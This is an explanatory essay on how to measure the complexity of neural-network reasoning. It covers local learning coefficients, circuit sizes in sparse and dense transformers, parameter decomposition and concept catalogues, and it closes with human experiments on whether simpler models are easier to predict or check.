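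A separate analysis of individual units in one trained network agrees with the sparsity score. More units held information about the easy feature, and only some of these later gained information about the hard one. Even the units with the most information about the hard feature usually responded more strongly to the easy one. The hard feature was therefore spread across fewer units but heavily mixed with the easy one.

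The difference in variance also affects which features a researcher finds. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature, but it stayed at chance on the hard one until they kept at least four directions. They warn that sparse autoencoders may have a similar bias, because their training favors accurate reconstruction of high-variance features. A dictionary could then omit a hard feature altogether, and there would be no weights to count for it.

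Learning order explains part of the difference in variance, since teaching the network the hard feature first reduces that difference. Another part comes from the many ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can compute exclusive-or as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and each method produces a different pattern in the units.

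It is unclear how far the sparsity result extends beyond these small networks. The related bias in variance isn't universal. With some optimisers, including the widely used Adam, it reversed slightly when the researchers also switched off a moderate share of units at random during training. Shape accounted for more variance than colour in some image networks, although they learned shape more slowly. In the ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues found no clear relationship between complexity and spread. Hiding some of the neurons did damage information about complex features more than information about simple ones, which suggests that the network stores complex features with fewer spare copies. Neither study found that harder features use more units, which would have to be true for the count to track the work of computing a feature.

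In principle, activations can reveal even less than this. The 2025 paper gives the example of *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If a network worked this way, linear probes would find almost nothing until the final decryption, even if the calculation were simple.

### How many parameters matter

The most obvious measure of a whole model's complexity is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. But many changes to a network's parameters leave its output the same. The *local learning coefficient* is a complexity measure for neural networks that accounts for this. Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), building on a branch of statistics called singular learning theory.

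Start from a trained network and consider all nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume that they occupy. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\ln\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ is a constant, $m$ is a whole number that affects the volume much less, and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. A low $\lambda$ means that many nearby settings work almost as well, so the solution doesn't require precise parameters.

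Suppose a model has one parameter and its loss is $w^2$. The loss is at most $\varepsilon$ when $w$ is between $-\sqrt\varepsilon$ and $\sqrt\varepsilon$, an interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/2$. With two parameters and a loss of $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the acceptable settings form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. But if the loss is $(w_1+w_2)^2$, it depends only on the sum of the parameters. The acceptable settings then form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1/2$ even though the model has two parameters. In general, $\lambda$ is at most half the number of parameters, and it can be far lower in a neural network.

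The last example resembles the earlier readout in which "red crown" and "red forehead" have identical values. The coefficient counts the two as one no matter how the model splits the weight between them, but the weight count can be one or two depending on the split.

The coefficient $\lambda$ doesn't generally equal half the number of nonzero weights, though. Suppose a least-squares readout has 25 uncorrelated concepts, only five of which have nonzero weights. Moving any of the other 20 weights away from zero would make the predictions worse, so all 25 weights must be set accurately and $\lambda$ is 12.5. Removing the 20 unused concepts from the model lowers $\lambda$ to 2.5 but leaves the number of nonzero weights at five. $\lambda$ equals half that number only when every weight in the model is nonzero and affects the predictions independently.

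Researchers usually have to estimate $\lambda$. The method of Lau and colleagues takes noisy training steps from the finished parameters, with a pull back toward the starting point, and records the average loss $\bar L$ along the way. With $n$ training examples and a starting loss of $L^*$, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n(\bar L-L^*)}{\ln n}$$

If $n$ is 10,000 and the average loss rises by 0.01, multiplying the rise by $n$ and dividing by $\ln n$ gives $100/9.21\approx10.9$. The researchers applied the method to linear networks with up to 100 million parameters and to image and language models.

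*You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an introductory post on the method, calls the coefficient arguably the correct measure of model complexity, but warns that it is hard to estimate accurately. The estimates depend on settings such as the step size and the strength of the pull, and can even be negative if the steps find parameters with a lower loss. The post aims only for estimates that put models in the right order. Exact values would help to check the estimates, but mathematicians have derived them only for certain kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) adds upper limits for another class. Researchers also haven't settled whether this is the right notion of complexity. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists as an open problem whether training minimises some form of complexity and, if so, which.

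The larger difficulty in measuring the complexity of a concept such as "red crown" is that the coefficient is defined for a set of parameters and a loss. The usual loss covers everything the model does, so a bird classifier gets one coefficient for all its concepts and species together. Researchers have also computed the coefficient for components of networks, but a concept may depend on many components, each of which may also contribute to many other concepts.

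One could replace the usual loss with the error in the model's value for "red crown". The coefficient would then describe how precisely the parameters must be set to preserve that concept, including parameters in the early layers that a weight count ignores. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) makes a similar change, measuring a related volume by how far the model's output probabilities move instead of how much its loss rises. But coefficients for separate concepts wouldn't add up to the model's total, because "red crown" and "red wing" may share most of the parameters that detect red.

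## Counting connections inside language models

A language model has dozens of tables of weights, whereas the bird classifier's final layer has only one. Even a simple behaviour, such as closing a quotation, depends on several of these tables in sequence. Researchers therefore count the parts of a *circuit*, a subset of a network's parts and connections that is enough to produce one behaviour, and treat a small circuit as a sign of simple reasoning.

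Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Researchers call the positions in a list *channels*. Each layer reads from the channels and adds its result back to them. *Attention* layers move information from one token's list to another's, while *MLP* layers apply a set of neurons to each list separately. At the end, the model converts the last token's list into a score for every possible next token.

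### Finding the smallest circuit

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) defines circuits in very fine detail. A *node* is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one of the main channels. An *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit, one neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges.

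The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which a model of Python code has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. They then looked for each task's circuit by *pruning*. Each node gets a number. If the number is positive, the node works as usual. Otherwise, its activation is fixed at its average over the training data. An optimiser adjusts these numbers to reduce the sum of the task loss and the circuit size, while the model's weights stay the same. The goal is to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means giving the correct token a probability of about 0.86. The circuit's size is the number of edges between the surviving nodes.

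### Training with most weights at zero

Ordinary models have large circuits and are *dense*, meaning that almost all their weights are nonzero. To address this, Gao and colleagues extend the idea of a sparse final layer to the whole network. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. They gradually keep fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

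In one comparison, a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. Part of that difference comes from measuring circuit size by the number of edges. If ten surviving channels feed ten surviving neurons, a dense model has all 100 edges, while a sparse one may have only ten. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) avoided this by counting nodes instead, using models trained on short stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller.

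Setting more weights to zero in a model of a given size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improves both. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have not scaled past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, an informal post from one of the researchers, says they accept the extra computation because the method is a straightforward way to guarantee sparse interactions without interference weights.

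Gao and colleagues also worked out by hand how three of the circuits operate. In the circuit that closes strings, two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is active on any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

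Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a high average indicates a nested list. Because the average falls as a list gets longer, the researchers predicted that the model would wrongly close only one bracket on long nested lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than the circuit's size is.

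### Does a small circuit mean disentangled reasoning?

Gao and colleagues take the smaller circuits as evidence that sparse models disentangle simple behaviours more. But a small circuit shows only that one task uses few parts of the model. Whether the model is entangled depends on whether those parts also serve other tasks.

They support the claim by showing that each circuit is both sufficient and necessary for its task. The model still does the task when they freeze everything outside the circuit, and does it badly when they remove only the circuit. Both tests look at one task at a time. A test of entanglement would remove one task's circuit and measure the damage to the other 19 tasks.

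The circuits' components also have connections outside the circuits, which suggests that other computations share some of them. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges in total. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that concepts in their more complex circuits are often still spread across nodes that also serve other functions, although much less than in dense models.

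A more basic worry is that pruning may find a circuit the model doesn't use. Drori tested this with a nonsense task in which the model had to continue an opening such as "when Rita left" with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. A sensible model of English would not do this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got over 95 per cent of cases right. The ordinary version, with "she" and "he", needed about ten.

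A commenter on the post, who works on a different way of dividing up networks, explained how pruning can produce behaviour that the full model lacks. Suppose four nodes contribute +3, −3, +2 and −2 to the score for "when", for a total of zero. Deleting the −3 node raises the total to +3, so the pruned model is much more likely to predict "when". In a network with thousands of nodes, an optimiser can choose from a huge number of such deletions.

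Even on sensible tasks, the pruned circuits could work differently from the model. In one task, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. After pruning, a node that had been active on male names became active on female names, with the opposite sign. The two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in such cases.

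These results don't apply directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes in the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name. The same behaviour in the same model might therefore need ten nodes or 100, depending on what replaces the deleted ones. This tenfold difference is nearly as large as the sixteenfold difference between sparse and dense models.

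Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. I think that is right, but it means the comparison between sparse and dense models needs repeating with a stricter search.

### What a single weight does

Sparse training might still make individual weights easier to understand, and researchers can test this without pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe when each weight matters. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write up to 100 short Python functions that might pick out those tokens. For example, a function might return true when the current token is "import" or "from".

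To score a function $f$, they compare four losses. $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model and $L_{\text{off}}$ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. $L_f$ is the loss when the weight works only where $f$ is true, and $L_{\neg f}$ is the loss when it works only where $f$ is false. Then

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_{\text{off}}-L_0},\qquad \text{inverse}=1-\frac{L_{\neg f}-L_0}{L_{\text{off}}-L_0}$$

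and the score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3000 to 2.3010. If the loss is 2.3001 with the weight working only where $f$ is true, and 2.3009 with it working only elsewhere, recovery is 0.9, inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens. Without that last condition, a function that is always true would pass for every weight.

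A function can also fit coincidences in the text used to propose it, so the researchers retested each function on new text. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The strictest test required a reliably high average over ten new samples.

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
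| Dense, short stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The sparse models are clearly ahead, and the gap remained when the researchers used other language models to write the functions. The absolute percentages are less certain, because they varied by up to 30 points with the choice of language model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that most parameters in sparse models have an explanation if the zeros count as explained. This adds little, because nearly all of that total comes from weights that do nothing. For example, if 99 per cent of a model's weights are zero and 15 per cent of the rest pass, the total is 99.15 per cent.

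The weights with the largest effects were the easiest to describe. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the strictest test. The dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large. Across all four models, the effects ranged from above 0.001 to below 0.000001, where measurement noise obscures them.

This is a good reason not to count every nonzero weight equally. Reporting how many edges account for most of the measured effect would be more informative. Those edges might still be hard to explain, since about three quarters of the high-impact weights failed the test.

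Some failures may be due to the test's limits. The Python functions look at nearby tokens, so they can't easily express "this phrase refers to a person" or "inside an unfinished quotation". The test also shows when a weight matters, but not what the model computes with it. One node can also need several descriptions. For example, for a neuron that was active mainly on numbers, the method gave separate descriptions to its nine input weights, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

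### Circuits made of neurons

Training a new sparse model doesn't explain an existing dense one. To explain dense models, researchers usually build circuits from sparse-autoencoder features because they assume that circuits made of neurons would be far larger. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this assumption depended partly on which numbers earlier researchers had called neurons.

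They tested how the language model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". Let $m$ be the amount by which the correct verb's score exceeds the wrong one's. The *faithfulness* of a circuit $C$ is

$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ comes from the whole model, $m(\varnothing)$ from the model with every node set to its average, and $m(C)$ from the model with only the circuit working normally. If these are 4, 0 and 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95.

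An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix of weights to produce its output. Earlier work had built circuits from the coordinates of the output. Arora and colleagues built them from the activations and got circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because a nonlinear function acts on each activation separately but not on each coordinate of the output.

They also improved how they chose neurons. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the singular and plural sentences by the slope of $m$ with respect to that activation. In a linear readout, this product is the difference between the neuron's contributions in the two sentences. In a deep network the slopes are noisy, so they held the nonlinear steps fixed while computing the slopes. With this change, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, making the circuits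 as sparse as those built from sparse-autoencoder features.

The circuit is much less compact when measured by the connections between those neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80 per cent.

Grouping neurons changes the count again. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the method found 257 influential neurons. The researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. A person might reasonably describe this reasoning in six steps, but that description would omit the other 234 neurons.

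Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their influence rather than searching for the combination with the lowest loss. This leaves less room for the misleading combinations that pruning can find. Drori expects circuits chosen this way to be more faithful for the same reason, but says someone should check this.

### Catalogues of named concepts

Another approach builds the concepts into the language model, as a concept bottleneck does for images. The company Guide Labs has trained a model called Steerling-8B with a library of more than 33,000 named concepts. In Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), the company describes how the model splits its final representation of each token into three parts:

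$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

The term $\hat k$ comes from the known concepts, $\hat u$ comes from further concepts that the model learned on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The layer that scores the next token is linear, so each score is exactly the sum of three contributions, one from each term. A short list of known concepts explains a prediction well only if the other two contributions are small.

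The designers chose the size of the concept library, so it is a poor measure of how complex the model's reasoning is. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside test of the model, reports that the library has 33,732 concepts and describes how the model gives each one a value between 0 and 1. The function that produces these values never reaches exactly 0, so a count of nonzero concepts would be 33,732 for every token, and a contribution count would be more useful.

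Guide Labs claims that its models become more interpretable as they grow. It trained families of models of different sizes and measured how accurately they detected concepts, how distinct the known and discovered parts were, how much of each prediction passed through concepts, and how well the learned concepts matched their names. All four measures improved with more computation. Increasing model size mainly improved detection and distinctness, and adding training data mainly improved how well concepts matched their names. Formulas using both model size and data explained 62 to 94 per cent of the variation, compared with 49 to 75 per cent for formulas using computation alone.

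These are the company's results for its own design. Its measure of "concept entanglement" compares only the known part with the discovered part, so a good score doesn't show that someone could change one named concept without disturbing another. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), reports that Steerling-8B scores within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

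Some researchers doubt that any catalogue of features, however large, would describe how a model reasons. They question the *strong feature hypothesis*, which holds that a model's whole computation consists of features that each have one meaning a person can understand. There is good evidence for the much weaker claim that models represent many concepts as directions.

A catalogue entry for "nesting depth" in the bracket circuit would be accurate, but it would omit that the model computes depth as an average over all the preceding tokens, so nobody could use the entry to predict the failure on long lists. Some knowledge may have no entry at all. For example, a model could make legal chess moves without any feature for the rule about knights, if the rule is implicit in the interactions among many other features.

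A catalogue that includes connections can still get them wrong. A *transcoder* is a network trained to imitate an MLP layer with sparse features, and a *cross-layer transcoder* lets each feature write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a test on a small logical model whose true computation the researchers knew. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. In the Dallas example, this would be like replacing the route from Dallas to Texas to Austin with a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The simpler circuit gives the same answer but misdescribes the reasoning.

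### Splitting the weights into simple parts

*Parameter decomposition* tries to avoid this problem by dividing up the model's own weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each table of weights as a sum

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

in which each part reads the activations along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along one direction, $u_c$. They train the parts so that the model needs as few as possible for each token.

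Counting parts would be meaningless without a limit on how complicated each part can be. Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers, points out in episode 41 of Filan's podcast AXRP that without this limit the whole network could serve as a single part, and the count would be one for every input. An earlier version of the method measured a part's complexity by adding up the ranks of its tables, where a table's rank is the number of independent directions it can write to. The 2026 version fixes every part's rank at one and penalises parts that are needed for many different tokens.

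The method also guards against the cancellations that mislead pruning. If the model doesn't need certain parts to process a token, its output should stay the same when any combination of them is removed, fully or partly. If two parts cancel, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one alone changes the output, the method counts both as necessary. During training, an adversary searches for the removals that change the output most, and the parts are adjusted to reduce that change.

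Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 were necessary for each token. Keeping only the necessary parts raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The parts held up reasonably well against an adversary that took 20 optimisation steps, but not against one that took 160. The figure of 205 therefore comes from an approximate description of the model. They note that complete resistance to such attacks may not be desirable.

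Their strongest result for counting is that the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when they varied the number available by a factor of eight. This count used a different criterion from the one behind the figure of 10,000. The number of transcoder features in use, by contrast, grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. A total that doesn't depend on the researcher's settings is more likely to reflect something about the model.

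The sparsity comparison is less decisive. Bushnaq and colleagues counted active parts per table, active parts per MLP layer and active parameters in total. At the same sparsity by any of these counts, their method reproduced the model better than transcoders did. But their method trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on one layer at a time. When both had the same objective, their method was no longer consistently better.

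How we decompose a model can also change whether a behaviour looks distributed. Attention layers consist of several *heads*, which researchers usually treat as separate units. In the same model, several heads attended strongly to recent tokens, and Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this behaviour to one pair of parts that spans the heads. The behaviour therefore depends mainly on two parts, even though it is distributed across several heads.

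Sharkey told Filan that he hadn't decided whether a network has one true decomposition. He suggested that people may just prefer the shortest and simplest explanation of what the network does. If so, the number of parts also depends on how they measure simplicity.

### Edges as description length

One way to compare circuits built from different parts is to treat the number of edges as a rough description length, since each edge takes some space to write down. This helps only if the description includes everything needed to understand the edges. A large enough dictionary could have a separate feature for every training example. Each circuit would then be tiny, but the dictionary would be as long as the data.

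Suppose a circuit has 1,000 edges among 10,000 possible neurons. Naming the two ends of an edge takes about 27 bits, so listing all the edges takes about 26,600 bits, not counting the values of their weights. Now suppose that replacing the neurons with a dictionary of a million features halves the number of edges to 500. Each edge now takes about 40 bits to name, so the list takes about 19,900 bits, which is only 25 per cent shorter.

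The description must also include the dictionary. If each feature is a direction with 1,000 coordinates, stored in 8 bits each, the dictionary takes eight billion bits. Neurons need no such addition, because they are already part of the model. Many circuits can use the same dictionary, so it is fair to divide its bits among them, but if it saves about 6,650 bits per circuit, it would take 1.2 million circuits to offset its length. If circuits made of neurons are already about as sparse as those made of dictionary features, as Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement, the dictionary may save no bits at all.

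## What experiments with people show

Researchers often count weights because they want explanations that people can follow. Experiments can test whether a low count helps, but the answer depends on the participant's task, such as predicting a model's output, noticing that the model has made a mistake, or judging whether an explanation is convincing.

### What a person has to work out

*Simulatability* is how well a person can work out what a model will output. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives a strict definition in which the person must be able to take an input and the model's parameters and go through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton points out that the difficulty could depend on the size of the whole model or on the computation needed for one prediction. These can be very different in a decision tree, which is a branching set of yes-or-no questions.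 A tree with nine questions on every path contains 511 questions in total, but each prediction uses only nine.

A sparse bottleneck layer offers no such shortcut. With an NEC of 5, checking the score for "woodpecker" takes about five multiplications, but confirming that none of the other 199 species scores higher takes about 1,000. The NEC therefore describes the effort of checking one score.

Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A deep enough decision tree or a linear model with enough features can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

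People can also follow an explanation without believing it. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) call a model more *comprehensible* if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it. For example, anyone could apply a model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling ones on even-numbered days, but few people would accept it. Catching a model's mistakes is a separate skill, since it requires some idea of what the right answer should be.

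### Predicting the output

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the cleanest test of whether a low count makes a model easier to predict. It reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same price after rounding, so only the presentation differed.

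After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model made the smallest errors. People who saw all eight weights made the largest errors, larger even than those of people who saw no weights. The researchers hadn't predicted this last result, but it appeared again when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices closer to the national median.

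In a pilot for a later experiment, participants who had seen the model's two weights on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's price, before they had seen that price. The researchers suspect that these participants had remembered the weights, which were $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

Wong and colleagues found a large advantage for sparse layers in image classifiers, although their experiment didn't vary how many features people saw. They took a network trained on ImageNet and gave it either a dense or a sparse final layer. Each task showed five features that the layer used for some class, with a rating of each feature's importance. The features appeared as synthetic images designed to activate them strongly. Participants, who weren't told the class, chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph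 to which the model gave the highest probability for that class.

Participants chose correctly in 63.0 per cent of tasks for the sparse layer and 35.6 per cent for the dense one, where guessing would give 33.3 per cent. There were about 1,000 tasks per layer, and up to five people answered each task. Participants still did better on the sparse layer when the correct photograph showed an object from a different class, with 57.3 per cent correct compared with 30.6 per cent for the dense layer.

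Both groups saw five features, so a shorter explanation can't be the cause. The five features may have covered more of what the sparse layer used. That layer used about 39 features per class, so participants saw roughly an eighth of them, compared with five out of 2,048 for the dense layer. Sparse training may also select features that are easier to recognise. In the film-review model, one of the dense layer's most heavily weighted features for positive reviews responded to negative words. Showing people five, ten and twenty features from each layer would help to separate these explanations. So far, the result supports training sparse layers more than it supports any particular count.

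Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested simulation in Lipton's strict sense. They asked 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear readout whose score becomes a probability) and a small neural network, all using invented data with two to five inputs. For the last two models, a form led participants through each multiplication and addition. Participants then had to give the model's answer for a slightly different input, without a new form.

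The table gives the percentage of correct answers among the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

| Model | First input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1 | 77.3 | 63.9 |
| Logistic regression | 63.7 | 62.3 | 45.7 |
| Neural network | 59.8 | 53.7 | 36.2 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 |

These scores are low for models that researchers usually call interpretable. Assuming that everyone who couldn't work out the first answer guessed, about 54 per cent of people worked it out for the tree and 27 per cent for the logistic regression. For the neural network, answers on the changed input were not clearly better than guessing.

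Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs for each prediction, which corresponds to the second of Lipton's two quantities. In one tree, an input that passes through five branching points takes 17 operations, and one that passes through ten takes 32. People took longer as the number of operations rose. The researchers also report in the paper's summary that accuracy falls, but within each type of model the drop was clear only for decision trees. The logistic regressions and neural networks covered narrower ranges of operations that didn't overlap, so it's hard to tell whether the neural networks were difficult because they had more operations or because they were neural networks.

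### How many terms people can handle

People find some concepts harder to use than others, but a count doesn't reflect this difference. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) tested this with sets of rules, varying their length, the number of newly defined terms and how often the same conditions recurred. In the workshop version, *An Evaluation of the Human Interpretability of Explanation*, the researchers wrote the rules by hand, with 2, 5 or 10 lines and 1, 3 or 5 new terms.

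A set of rules about birds might define a "drummer" as a bird with a chisel-shaped bill and a stiff tail, then use "drummer" in every later line instead of repeating both conditions. The definition makes the rules shorter, but the reader has to learn a new idea. In the experiments, newly defined terms affected performance more than repeated conditions did, across different tasks and subjects. Slack and colleagues say an early report on this work covers six studies with 150 people each. People took longer to use more complex rules, but the researchers found no significant link between complexity and accuracy.

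Researchers who replace neurons with dictionary features face the same trade-off. If one feature replaces ten neurons, the count falls from ten to one, but the reader has to learn what the feature means. The replacement is worthwhile if the feature has a familiar meaning, such as "red crown", and less so if it needs a paragraph of explanation.

Even familiar concepts become harder to check when there are many of them. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, recruited 125 people through Mechanical Turk and gave each of them ten photographs of scenes. Three groups marked which concepts were present in each photograph, from a list of 8, 16 or 32, while a computer updated the scores of four possible classes. A fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts. In the table of results, "concepts found" is the average share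 of the concepts present in a photograph that people marked.

| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts found | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

When people had more concepts to mark, they took longer and missed a larger share of them, but the accuracy of the predictions barely changed. For the groups with concepts, the predicted answer was the class that scored highest based on a participant's marks. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct marks lead to the model's answer, so every wrong prediction in those groups came from mistakes in marking. With a longer list, some concepts may have made up for others that people missed. But because the computer did the arithmetic, these figures don't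 measure how well people could combine 32 weights themselves.

The small lead over example images is also uncertain, because accuracy varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points.

Ramaswamy and colleagues then showed participants how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the model, and asked them to choose one. Of the participants, 28 per cent chose 8 concepts, 33 per cent chose 16, 21 per cent chose 32 and 6 per cent chose 64. The researchers recommend a limit of 32. These results show what people will accept, since nobody had to use an explanation with more than 32 concepts. The participants also had little experience of machine learning, and the researchers note that a developer looking for faults might accept a longer explanation if it were more accurate.

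### Catching the model's mistakes

Being able to predict a model might help people decide when to rely on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this by showing participants the model's predicted price for an apartment and then asking them to estimate its sale price themselves. People who saw the two-feature model and its weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than participants were on average.

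The last two apartments in the first experiment were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model doesn't include the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it adds $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone and overestimates the price. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment gave the same result. For the other unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model's price.

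The third experiment had 1,000 participants, who priced all the apartments before they heard about the model and revised their estimates afterwards. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model's price:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ the revised one and $m$ the price the model predicts. Someone who moves from $1.0 million to $1.2 million when the model predicts $1.4 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice was about the same for the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes on unusual apartments.

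The researchers suggested two reasons for the difference. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while looking at their guess of the model's price. Those who could simulate the model well were looking at a guess that was too high, which may have pulled their own estimate upwards. The weights may also have distracted people from the odd layout, which they were more likely to notice if they had priced the apartment themselves first.

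The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guess and used only the two-feature model. Some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again corrected the model less if they saw the weights, but with it, seeing the weights made no significant difference. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the earlier guess and can be largely removed by a simple warning.

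Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the effect to information overload, but that seems a strong term for a model with two weights and a constant. Perhaps seeing the calculation makes a price look justified, so people check the apartment less carefully. A warning would help under either explanation. In the earlier experiments, using fewer features had no strong effect on whether people corrected mistakes.

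Visible weights did help the researchers, who chose the unusual apartments by looking at the weight on bathrooms and working out where the model would fail. Someone with time to study a model may therefore find mistakes that a person making quick estimates would miss.

The experiments covered only one kind of model and one subject area, and all the participants were laypeople. People given the two-feature model could also see six facts that it ignored, and may have trusted it less for that reason.

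### Finding an explanation convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people find short rules more convincing than long ones that work about equally well. They used pairs of rules about poisonous mushrooms, the quality of living in cities, traffic accidents and film ratings. In one pair, the long rule identified edible mushrooms by their gills, stalk, rings and spores, while the short one used only their smell. Participants said which rule in each pair was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it.

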